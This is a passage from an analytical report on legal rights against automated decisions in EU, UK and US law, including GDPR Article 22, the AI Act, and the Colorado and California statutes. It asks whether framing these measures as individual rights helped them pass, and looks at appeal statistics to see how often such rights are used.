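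It can also be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the final Austrian decision, and it sent the case back to Vienna to be finished.

### Who reconsiders, and what can change

Article 22(3) provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, this person should have the authority to change the outcome and should assess all the relevant data, including anything Ines adds. The GDPR doesn't set a standard for the review or require anyone independent to be involved.

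Her chances depend on what went wrong. If the agency's data are false, she is in a strong position, because Article 16 of the GDPR obliges the agency to correct them and the bank can then look at a new score. If the problem is her irregular income, the data are accurate and she disagrees with how much they count. She can explain that decorators earn little in January and plenty in May, and a sensible reviewer might approve the loan. But if the reviewer listens and refuses again, the bank has probably complied with Article 22. She can still go to court or claim compensation if the bank infringed the GDPR and this caused her damage, but the GDPR does not entitle her to credit.

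Under SCHUFA, if the score is itself the decision, the agency has to provide a human to review it, but that reviewer cannot grant the loan. The bank's staff can disregard the score but cannot recalculate it. The CJEU did not explain how the two reviews fit together, so Ines would do well to write to both companies.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit gives borrowers a right to an explanation from the lender, and to a review of both the assessment and the decision, when the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The processing does not have to be solely automated, so the rights also cover a refusal by a loan officer who relied on software. The directive gives no equivalent rights to people whom software rejects for a job or a flat.

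### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to Ines's case, but only one gives her a right.

Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design it so that people can oversee it properly. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign that oversight to competent people. Ines cannot invoke either article. The overseer might supervise thousands of decisions and never open her file, or might notice a fault that no applicant could have found.

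Article 26(11) requires the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about her. *The EU AI Act* (2026), from the law firm blog Data Protection Report, describes such deployer duties as a natural extension of existing data protection and employment law.

Article 86 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

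Article 86 improves on the GDPR mainly by covering decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, whether or not a person was involved. Adding a loan officer does not take the bank out of the Act either. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the summary in *AI Act: enforced, delayed, and amended* (2026) by Kowalski of the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

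Article 86 may have limited practical impact, according to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. This argument is convincing for fully automated refusals, since Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the explanation, but less so for decisions a person makes using an AI system's score, which the GDPR's right often doesn't cover.

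The weakness of Article 86 is that it gives people a right to an explanation but no right to challenge the decision or have a person review it. For that they need another law, such as the consumer credit directive or a ban on discrimination. The European consumer federation BEUC, which says it successfully called for the right to an explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

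Article 86 also applies 16 months earlier than Articles 14 and 26. All three were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules on high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Those rules include Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date, according to the amended timetable that Eduverse reprints in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

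As the law is worded, Ines has had a right to an explanation since August. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027, so the bank could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Until then, the bank also has no duty to tell her that it uses such a system, so she might not know to ask for an explanation.

The high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Lenders update their scoring models fairly often, so whether the rules cover an older model will depend largely on whether an update counts as a significant change.

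### The British alternative

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D, from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The solicitor Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles apply only to decisions made from that day on.

A British bank no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using Ines's data, but legitimate business interests can be enough. Under Article 22C, it must also give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

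If Ines objects, she is about as well off in Britain as in the EU, but the rules differ for applicants who do not object. An EU bank without a valid exception breaks the law each time its software refuses somebody, even if nobody complains. In Britain the same refusals are lawful as long as the safeguards are available. The UK therefore now largely treats Article 22 as a set of rights to invoke, a change it made about two years after the CJEU read the article as a prohibition. It kept the prohibition for decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions similar to the EU's.

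The British text is clearer about "solely". Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This puts into statute what the EU leaves to guidelines and courts, and it should cover decisions where the officer only clicks "refuse". The same Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, a decision would not count as automated if an official could have intervened but didn't.

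Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, declare whether a particular arrangement involves people meaningfully and whether a type of decision is significant. They can add to the safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C. A government could use these powers to protect more people, or to remove a whole class of decisions from the rules without a new Act. SCHUFA doesn't bind British courts, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU, so those courts may or may not treat a credit agency's score as a decision.

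### The provisions side by side

| Provision | Trigger | Entitlement | Main exceptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Use of personal data; for the logic, an Article 22 decision | Notice, access to data, explanation | Trade secrets and other people's data, case by case | Data protection authority, courts |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similar effect | No such decision without an exception; otherwise human intervention and a right to contest | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | Data protection authority, courts |
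| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | High-risk system | None for the individual; the provider must make oversight possible | Older systems with unchanged design | Market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) (from December 2027) | High-risk system that makes or assists a decision | Notice | As for Article 14 | Market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 (August 2026 on paper) | Decision based on a high-risk system's output | Explanation | Restrictions in other laws; rights that EU law already gives | Market surveillance authority |
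| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention, right to contest | Stricter limits for sensitive data | Data protection regulator, courts |

Ines could complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that enforce the AI Act. For a bank's lending systems, this will normally be the financial supervisor. In some countries, though, she might not find out whom to write to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission in the summer of 2026 which authority would be their contact point.

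The penalties are uneven as well. A bank that fails to tell applicants about a high-risk system will risk a fine of up to €15 million or three per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act does not apply that maximum to Article 86, the right to an explanation, so each member state has to set its own penalty for a bank that ignores a request for one.

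## Did the individual form help these measures become law?

In 2025 and 2026, politicians in Colorado, California and the European Union cut back, blocked or delayed several rules on automated decisions. On the whole, rights for affected people survived better than duties on the systems' developers and operators. This is the best evidence for the claim that such measures pass because they take the form of individual rights. But the parts that survived were also cheaper for most businesses, and in 2025 California and New York enacted laws on catastrophic AI risk that give the people at risk no rights to invoke.

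### Why the form might help

An individual right protects particular people, who can testify about how they were harmed. A committee can hear from a woman whose application for a flat was rejected by software, but no witness can describe experiencing a four-point fall in the share of decisions made by people. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1968 that the public will gladly pay for one sick child's operation but barely react when a lost tax lets hospitals decline and a few more patients die. If legislators respond the same way, a bill with identifiable victims has an advantage.

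Rights are also easy to draft, because legislators can borrow wording from older laws. Laws have given people rights to see and correct their files since the 1970s, and American lenders have long had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

The EU's legal powers may also favour the individual form. Its treaties give everyone a right to the protection of personal data and let the EU legislate to protect it, but they contain nothing about the balance between people and machines. A drafter who wants to act on the structural concern therefore has a reason to restate it as a wrong to individuals.

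One possible explanation is that individual rights cost companies little, so companies have less reason to oppose them. Suppose a lender's software refuses 50,000 people a year, one in a hundred asks for a review, and each review takes $40 of staff time. The right then costs the lender $20,000 a year. An annual impact assessment costs the same however many people complain, so the lender has more reason to fight it. This explanation works only if few people use the right. If half of those refused asked for a review, the lender would pay $1 million a year.

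Victims, templates and legal powers could explain how a right gets into a bill, and cost could explain why it survives the bargaining. Colorado provides a test of this because its legislature put both forms into one act and later chose which to keep.

### Colorado's two acts

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to enact broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI, the National Law Review reported. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats people of different races, ages, sexes and so on. It covered "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced it for decisions made from 1 January 2027.

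| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes the decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" the decision |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk programme | A policy and programme that the deployer reviews regularly | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
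| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice beforehand | Directly to the consumer, if possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons, the AI system's contribution, the types and sources of data | A description of the decision and the technology's role, with further details on request |
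| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, "if technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to put things right (until 2030) |

At first sight, the evidence supports the claim that the individual form helped these measures become law. The successor to the 2024 act dropped the heaviest system duties but kept notice, explanation, correction and human review. It also had much wider support. Nine legislators put their names to the 2024 act, compared with 45 for its successor, including several Republicans.

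But the rights also became weaker. Under the 2024 act, a landlord who rejected a tenant would have had to state the principal reasons. Under the new act, the landlord could say that a screening score counted heavily without saying that an old eviction case had lowered it. The attorney general has to adopt rules on these explanations by January 2027, and those rules may require that detail.

The test for which decisions count is also narrower. Under the 2024 test, a decision counted if the AI system's contribution could have altered the outcome. The 2026 act requires that the output actually affected the outcome, which is harder to show when the landlord also had other doubts about the tenant. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) regards the new standard as more precise, and it probably is for a business deciding whether the act applies.

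The provisions on human review became stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The 2024 act did not define human review. The 2026 act requires a reviewer who has training and the authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. On paper, this definition is better than anything in the GDPR.

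The limit on the right is weaker, though. A company with staff can nearly always arrange a technically feasible review, but it could argue that half an hour of a trained reviewer's time is not commercially reasonable for a $300 loan. The act does not define "commercially reasonable". According to *Colorado Legislature Passes Major Rewrite of Landmark AI Act, Shifting Compliance Focus* (2026), some legal analysts think the standard could be unworkable in high-volume consumer credit. The two changes also work against each other, because a more demanding review costs more and is therefore easier to call unreasonable.

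Neither act lets people sue over a breach of these rights. Somebody whose request for review goes unanswered has to rely on the attorney general to act. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the new act in its first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a post. People can still sue for discrimination under older laws, and the 2026 act helps them a little by voiding contracts that shift liability for it between developers and deployers. But if the legislature had mainly wanted to empower individuals, it would presumably have let them enforce their new rights.

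Colorado also kept some system duties. Developers must still give deployers documentation about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and both must keep records for at least three years. Everyone must also receive the notice beforehand, whether or not they ask for it. These duties are fairly cheap to meet, while the parts of the individual rights that Colorado trimmed were more expensive. Cost therefore explains what survived better than the individual form does.

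### Pressure on Colorado

The 2024 act faced opposition before anybody sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Business groups also pressed for changes. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that the legislature spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the act but managed only to postpone its start from February to June 2026. In autumn 2025 a working group of legislators, officials and other interested parties set out to break the deadlock. It published a proposal on 17 March 2026 that became the basis for the new act.

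Federal pressure on the Colorado act grew in December 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14365 singled it out as an example of excessive state regulation and directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to contest such laws in court. The AI company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. xAI and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court did so on 27 April 2026, the National Law Review reports. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it on 9 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

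The lawsuit seems to have hurried the legislature more than it shaped the text, since the working group made its proposal six weeks before the court's order. The executive order could have influenced the proposal, but by then the legislature had been trying to weaken the act for more than a year.

The lawsuit centered on the duties concerning algorithmic discrimination. These were system duties, but they also dealt with one of the most divisive subjects in American politics. A duty to test software for arithmetic errors might have survived. Colorado removed the system duties and the subject of discrimination together, so its experience cannot show whether the form or the subject caused the trouble.

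Lobbying may partly explain how the individual form helped these measures become law. If businesses fight system duties but tolerate individual rights, a measure framed as an individual right meets less opposition. The competing explanation is that businesses fight whatever costs them most, regardless of its form. The notices and explanations were trimmed even though they are individual rights, which suggests that cost mattered more.

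### The European package

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part would have rewritten Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. Organisations could have relied on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead.

Many member states did not want to reopen the GDPR. On 20 February 2026 the Cypriot government, which was chairing the Council of the EU (where the member states negotiate), circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi found that the change to Article 22 and several others appeared to have been dropped, and it welcomed all of these deletions (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Around the same time, Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision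 of GDPR* described a text that removed all the substance of the Commission's plan.

But the talks continued. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised text in May added passages to the preamble on pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers in data with codes). A later note from the Council of the EU refers to amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, kept the existing definition of personal data. But the German news site netzpolitik.org, whose coverage is collected under *Digitaler Omnibus*, summed up the position as more AI training and less data protection.

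The February deletion is therefore good evidence of what member states disliked in one round of talks. It does not establish that the October agreement left Article 22 unchanged, much less that the final law will. The Council has yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's rules on data protection and electronic privacy. That count comes from *Ranking* (2026), in which the Austrian privacy organisation noyb graded the amendments by whether they would help or harm privacy.

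In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a separate law that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 kept its original date. Someone who thinks the individual form helped these measures become law could therefore say that the EU spared two individual rights and delayed the duties on companies.

This contrast is weaker than it seems, because a preference for the status quo would explain both outcomes. Article 22 has applied since 2018, whereas the high-risk duties had never applied, so in both cases politicians left companies doing roughly what they were already doing. The postponement also delayed the requirement to notify people about high-risk systems and left Article 86 with little to apply to. The Commission was not especially protective of individual rights either, since its package also proposed limits on access requests.

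The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. This gives the individual form a different role from the one the causal claim proposes. A company can answer a request for an explanation without a technical standard, but it can hardly prove that its system is accurate enough until somebody has settled how to measure accuracy. System duties may be more exposed to delay, even when nobody opposes them, because they depend more on standards, guidance and authorities.

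In the same vote, Parliament also approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which use AI to make fake naked images of real people. The victims are clearly identifiable, yet Parliament responded with a prohibition. Sympathy for victims can help a bill pass even when the bill doesn't give them a right to invoke.

### California's veto and signature

Within a year, California's legislature passed two bills on software that manages workers, both by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. Both bills included individual rights for workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025 and signed SB 947 in September 2026.

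The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' notice before first using an automated system that affected pay, schedules, promotion or most other working conditions. Employers would also have had to notify job applicants and keep a list of all the systems they used. A worker's representative could have received the notice in the worker's place. If an employer disciplined or fired somebody mainly because of a system's output, that person could have asked for a copy of up to 12 months of their data.

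In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and to restrictions he thought were too broad. He also said that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency "partially covered" some of the issues, but Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he did not explain to what extent.

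He also complained that the bill failed to "directly address incidents of misuse". Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised this way of thinking because it looks for an agent who did something wrong. The bill's notices and lists would have applied even where nobody had done anything wrong. They were the part of SB 7 closest to the structural concern, because they would have shown workers how many decisions their employer was handing to software.

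SB 947 dropped the advance notices and the lists, and with them the notice to job applicants. It covers employees but not independent contractors, so a delivery platform's drivers may get nothing from it. The right to a copy of 12 months of data became a right to a description of the data. What remains, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies from July 2027:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee.
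- An employer that relies primarily on a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person cannot.
- The employee must receive a written notice with the decision and can ask which of their data the system used.

In some ways SB 947 is stricter than SB 7, which required a person to review the output and gather other relevant information but did not say what should happen if that information contradicted the output. SB 947 also puts the burden of proof on the employer once somebody has shown that a system was used to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not mainly rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

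The most important part of the act is a limit on employers rather than an individual right. The ban on relying solely on software and the duty to corroborate apply to every disciplinary decision the act covers, whether or not the employee objects. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version would have let workers sue for damages, but the legislature removed this provision, the most individual element of the bill. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, with a penalty of $500 per violation. If the individual form helped the bill pass, it is odd that legislators gave up the right to sue and kept a limit on employers.

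A simpler explanation is that McNerney removed what Newsom had complained about. SB 7 burdened every employer with a scheduling tool, while most of SB 947's burdens arise when an employer wants to discipline or fire somebody. Support for SB 947 was also collective. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's source, and both bills let a union waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

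### Laws that passed without it

Two weeks before he vetoed SB 7, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It gives people who might be harmed by such a catastrophe no right to an explanation or review. It does protect employees who report dangers and lets them sue over retaliation, but this right serves to uncover violations of the developers' duties.

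Within two weeks, the same governor accepted a law made up almost entirely of system duties and rejected one that contained individual rights. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing AI rules as individual rights makes them acceptable.

SB 53 has a history much like SB 947's. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers build in a way to shut their models down and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. One of his objections was that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. SB 53 required much less, mostly publication and reporting, and passed. In each pair of bills the form stayed roughly the same and the obligations became lighter or narrower. The California bills therefore support a rule of thumb that reducing a bill's burdens helps it become law, but they give little evidence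 that using individual rights does.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It too relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and the state's attorney general can seek fines.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, is older than either and has applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. People harmed by a model can't invoke these duties. The chapter wasn't in the Commission's original proposal either. Legislators added it during negotiations, as ChatGPT and similar systems spread, so they were willing to add system duties to the law.

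The rest of the AI Act also began without individual rights. The Commission's draft of April 2021 banned some practices and imposed many duties for high-risk systems, but it gave affected people no right to complain or obtain an explanation. Data protection authorities criticised the omission. The Council's position of December 2022 still had no right to an explanation. Parliament added one in June 2023, along with a right to complain and the fundamental rights assessment that became Article 27. The Commission and the Council were therefore ready to legislate without the right to an explanation. Including it may have made the final text more attractive to Parliament, which approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, but a majority that large probably didn't depend on one article.

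The 2021 draft also shows that templates and legal powers can favour either individual rights or system duties. The Commission borrowed from EU product safety law, which requires manufacturers of lifts or toys to assess risks and prepare technical files before selling their products. As its legal basis, it relied mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market. System duties therefore had a precedent and a legal basis at least as convenient as those for individual rights.

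The most likely reason duties passed in California and failed in Colorado is that California's applied to far fewer companies. The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power, which at present means a handful of firms. Colorado's 2024 act covered employers, landlords, lenders, hospitals and insurers across the state, though small deployers were exempt from some of the duties. Individual rights that few people invoke have the same political advantage as SB 53's duties, because most businesses can ignore them.

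### When the form gets in the way

In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), Priscilla Regan argues that framing privacy as an individual right made it harder to pass laws protecting it. She studied three disputes in the US Congress, over computerised records, wiretapping and lie detectors. Congress began debating computerised records in the mid-1960s but did not pass the Privacy Act until 1974. It took until 1986 to extend its wiretapping law to electronic communications, and until 1988 to ban most private employers from using lie detectors.

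Regan argued that the individual framing of privacy was one reason laws to protect it were delayed and weak. When legislators treat privacy as one person's interest, they weigh it against interests that sound larger, such as efficient government, catching criminals or an honest workforce, and it usually loses. The organisations opposing privacy protections also had money and staff, while the people who would benefit were scattered. By her account, supporters of a ban on lie detectors made progress when they stressed that the machines were unreliable and unfair to workers. She proposed defending privacy as a social value, partly because nobody can have much of it unless everyone has a minimum.

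In Regan's history, the Senate's version of the Privacy Act would have created a permanent commission to watch over government databases. The final act gave people rights to see and correct their federal records, with a right to sue, but reduced the commission to a temporary body that could only study the subject. As in Colorado, the rights survived and the institution did not. This is compatible with Regan's thesis, since she was explaining why laws were weak as well as why they were late. The individual form may make it easier to pass a law but harder to pass a strong one.

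Privacy in the 1960s differs from AI in 2026. Her cases also don't include a comparable bill with a collective framing that Congress passed quickly, so she could show that the individual framing lost arguments, but not that another framing would have won them.

Opponents of regulation can also use the language of rights. In April 2025, Montana enacted a "right to compute", which protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The government may restrict this only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a strict test that American courts normally reserve for constitutional rights. Legislators in several other states have introduced similar bills. A later Montana legislature could repeal the act, but until then a state agency that wanted to require impact assessments might have to justify them under this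 test.

Montana's law was written to restrain regulation. It has an identifiable beneficiary and a familiar legal form, and it costs businesses very little. If the individual form helps bills pass, it also helps bills that restrain regulation. The law still includes a small system duty, requiring a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure.

### What the cases add up to

| Measure | Form | Fate | Bearing on the causal claim |
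|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | System duties and individual rights | Enacted, then replaced | Mixed: the duties passed but did not last |
| Colorado, 2026 | Mainly individual rights, with notices and records | Enacted | For |
| EU proposal on Article 22 | Weaker individual right | Absent from the Council's February draft; negotiations continue | Weakly for |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly system duties | Enacted in 2024, postponed in 2026 | Weakly for |
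| SB 7, California | Notices, lists, limits on employers, individual rights | Vetoed | Against |
| SB 947, California | Limits on employers, individual rights | Enacted | Mixed: lost the right to sue |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | System duties | In force | Against |
| SB 53, California | System duties, protection for whistleblowers | Enacted | Against |
| RAISE Act, New York | System duties | Enacted | Against |
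| US Privacy Act, 1974 | Individual rights, with the oversight commission removed | Enacted | For, though the law was weak |
| Right to compute, Montana | Individual right against regulation | Enacted | For, but in the opposite cause |

The coding involves judgement. Under the definitions used here, a notice that an employer must send to everyone is a system duty because nobody has to ask for it, but many lawyers would call it part of the worker's right to know. On that reading, the veto of SB 7 is stronger evidence against the causal claim, and Colorado's 2026 act consists almost entirely of rights.

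A larger problem is how the cases were selected. They are well known because legislators enacted them or fought over them publicly, and nearly all of them became law. If every law in the sample contains individual rights, that may only mean that nearly every bill does. The bills that failed are therefore as important as those that passed. In March 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a bill modelled on Colorado's 2024 act, which included rights to explanation, correction and appeal. In Congress, general privacy bills with many individual rights failed in 2022 and 2024, and successive versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require impact assessments, have failed since 2019.

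Adding these failures would make the list longer without making it representative. Someone who already believes one explanation will remember the cases that fit it. With eleven cases and at least five plausible causes (form, cost, breadth, subject and outside pressure), several explanations will fit fairly well.

A better test would start with every bill on automated decisions in, say, all 50 American states over five years. Researchers would code each bill's form from its first version, without knowing whether it passed, along with how many businesses it covered and what it would cost them. They could then compare bills that were similar except in form. They could also track individual clauses, since amendments show what legislators give up to win votes.

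Even this might not settle whether the form helped. Suppose 12 of 100 rights-based bills pass and 8 of 100 duty-based bills do. Even if the form made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three.

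## How many people use these rights, and what do they get?

Businesses have little reason to oppose a right that few people use. Figures on use are incomplete, but most suggest that only a small share of affected people contest a decision. In the best-documented case, private health insurance for older Americans, patients appealed about one refusal in nine in 2024 and won four out of five appeals. Low use may mean that most decisions are right, or that people don't notice the wrong ones or don't think them worth contesting.

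### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

An individual right corrects a wrong decision only if the person affected learns enough about its basis to realise that it is wrong, contests it and wins. The number of corrected errors is therefore a product:

corrected errors = errors × share who realise × share of those who contest × share of those who win

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong. If half of the 5,000 people affected realise it (2,500), a tenth of those contest the decision (250), and 60% of those win (150), the right corrects 3% of the errors.

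| Scenario | Realise | Contest | Win | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | 60% | 150 |
| Everyone who contests wins | 50% | 10% | 100% | 250 |
| Everyone affected realises | 100% | 10% | 60% | 300 |
| Everyone who realises contests | 50% | 100% | 60% | 1,500 |

The share who contest is the smallest and has by far the most room to grow, although doubling any of the shares would double the number of errors corrected. Even if everyone affected realised the error and every challenge succeeded, the right would correct only 500 of the 5,000 errors.

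The shares also affect each other. People who expect to lose are less likely to contest a decision. If contesting became easier, more people with weak cases would try it and the success rate would probably fall, so the last row of the table is optimistic.

### When paying is cheaper than repairing

Suppose each error withholds $500 that the deployer owed the person, and each review costs $40. The 250 challenges then cost the deployer $10,000 in reviews and $75,000 in payments, or $85,000 in total. Repairing the software would cost $200,000, and the deployer would also have to pay all 5,000 people what it owed them, another $2.5 million. Ignoring the errors would be far cheaper even if the repair were free. The two options would cost the same only if all 5,000 people contested and won.

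A penalty could give the deployer a reason to repair the software, but each of the 150 successful challenges would have to cost it nearly $18,000, about 36 times what the person lost.

A deployer has more reason to fix errors that also hurt it. A lender that wrongly refuses a good customer loses the profit on the loan. If that profit averages $100, the 5,000 errors cost the lender $500,000, and the $200,000 repair pays for itself even if nobody complains. The lender has to know about the errors first, and a few hundred challenges that point to the same fault would reveal them at little expense. Individual rights are therefore most likely to improve a system when the deployer would want to fix it anyway, and least likely when the errors save the deployer money.

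### Why so few people claim

In a 1980–81 article, the American legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how an injury becomes a legal dispute. The person has to recognise the experience as an injury ("naming"), hold somebody else responsible for it ("blaming") and ask that party for a remedy ("claiming"). A dispute begins when the other party refuses. People drop out at every stage, and those who drop out early do not appear in the records of courts or regulators.

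Automated decisions make blaming especially difficult. Ines, the decorator, knows that her bank refused her a loan, but she may well assume that the computer was right and that her irregular income was the problem. An explanation could correct that impression or strengthen it. She can blame the agency if the bank tells her that the agency's file lists an unpaid phone bill, but she may blame herself if she is told that her income was too irregular, even if the bank gives irregular income more weight than it deserves.

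People also need to know about a right before they can use it. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 65% of respondents had heard of the right to access their data, but only 41% knew of a right to have a say when decisions are automated. The rights people used most were the rights to object to direct marketing (24%), access their data (18%) and correct it (16%).

### Medicare Advantage appeals

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the American public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before they give expensive treatment. Insurers have to report their refusals and appeals to the government, so the figures are unusually complete. The health policy organisation KFF published the latest in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026):

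- Insurers decided 52.8 million requests.
- They refused 4.1 million of these (7.7%) in full or in part.
- Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, or roughly 470,000.
- Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals in full or in part, or roughly 380,000.

The people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so it doesn't follow that four in five refusals were wrong. KFF also points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. In those cases the refusal was reasonable given the information the insurer had, and the appeal succeeded because the doctor sent the missing documents.

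Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million refusals that weren't appealed were wrong, so the share of errors that appeals correct is also unknown. The following estimates assume that every reversal corrected an error. If all the unappealed refusals were right, appeals corrected every error. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected 11.5% of errors, and if they were wrong half as often, about a fifth.

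The trend suggests that many of the refusals people didn't appeal were wrong. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the success rate of appeals stayed above 80% every year. If people had been appealing all the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the success rate. This is not conclusive, because the mix of refusals may also have changed.

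Success rates on appeal vary widely between programs and between insurers. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior approval for far fewer services, people appealed just 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won only 28.7% of those appeals. Among private insurers, Centene refused 12.3% of requests and reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51%. An insurer that reverses nearly every appealed refusal is either refusing too readily or doing a poor job of collecting documents the first time.

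These figures are only a rough guide to automated decisions. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data do not separate refusals that involved AI from those that did not. Patients also have an advantage that Ines lacks, because the doctor who requested the treatment can help them appeal. The share of people who contest a refused loan or job application could easily be lower.

### Complaints under the GDPR

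Comparable figures don't exist for Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation doesn't require companies to publish how many people contest an automated decision or how many succeed, although EU law requires online platforms to report on appeals against their moderation. Regulators count only the people who complain to a public authority, many of whom have already complained to the company.

National authorities together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?*, which summarizes the European Commission's 2024 review. That is about one complaint for every 4,500 people in the EU, counting every kind of data protection problem.

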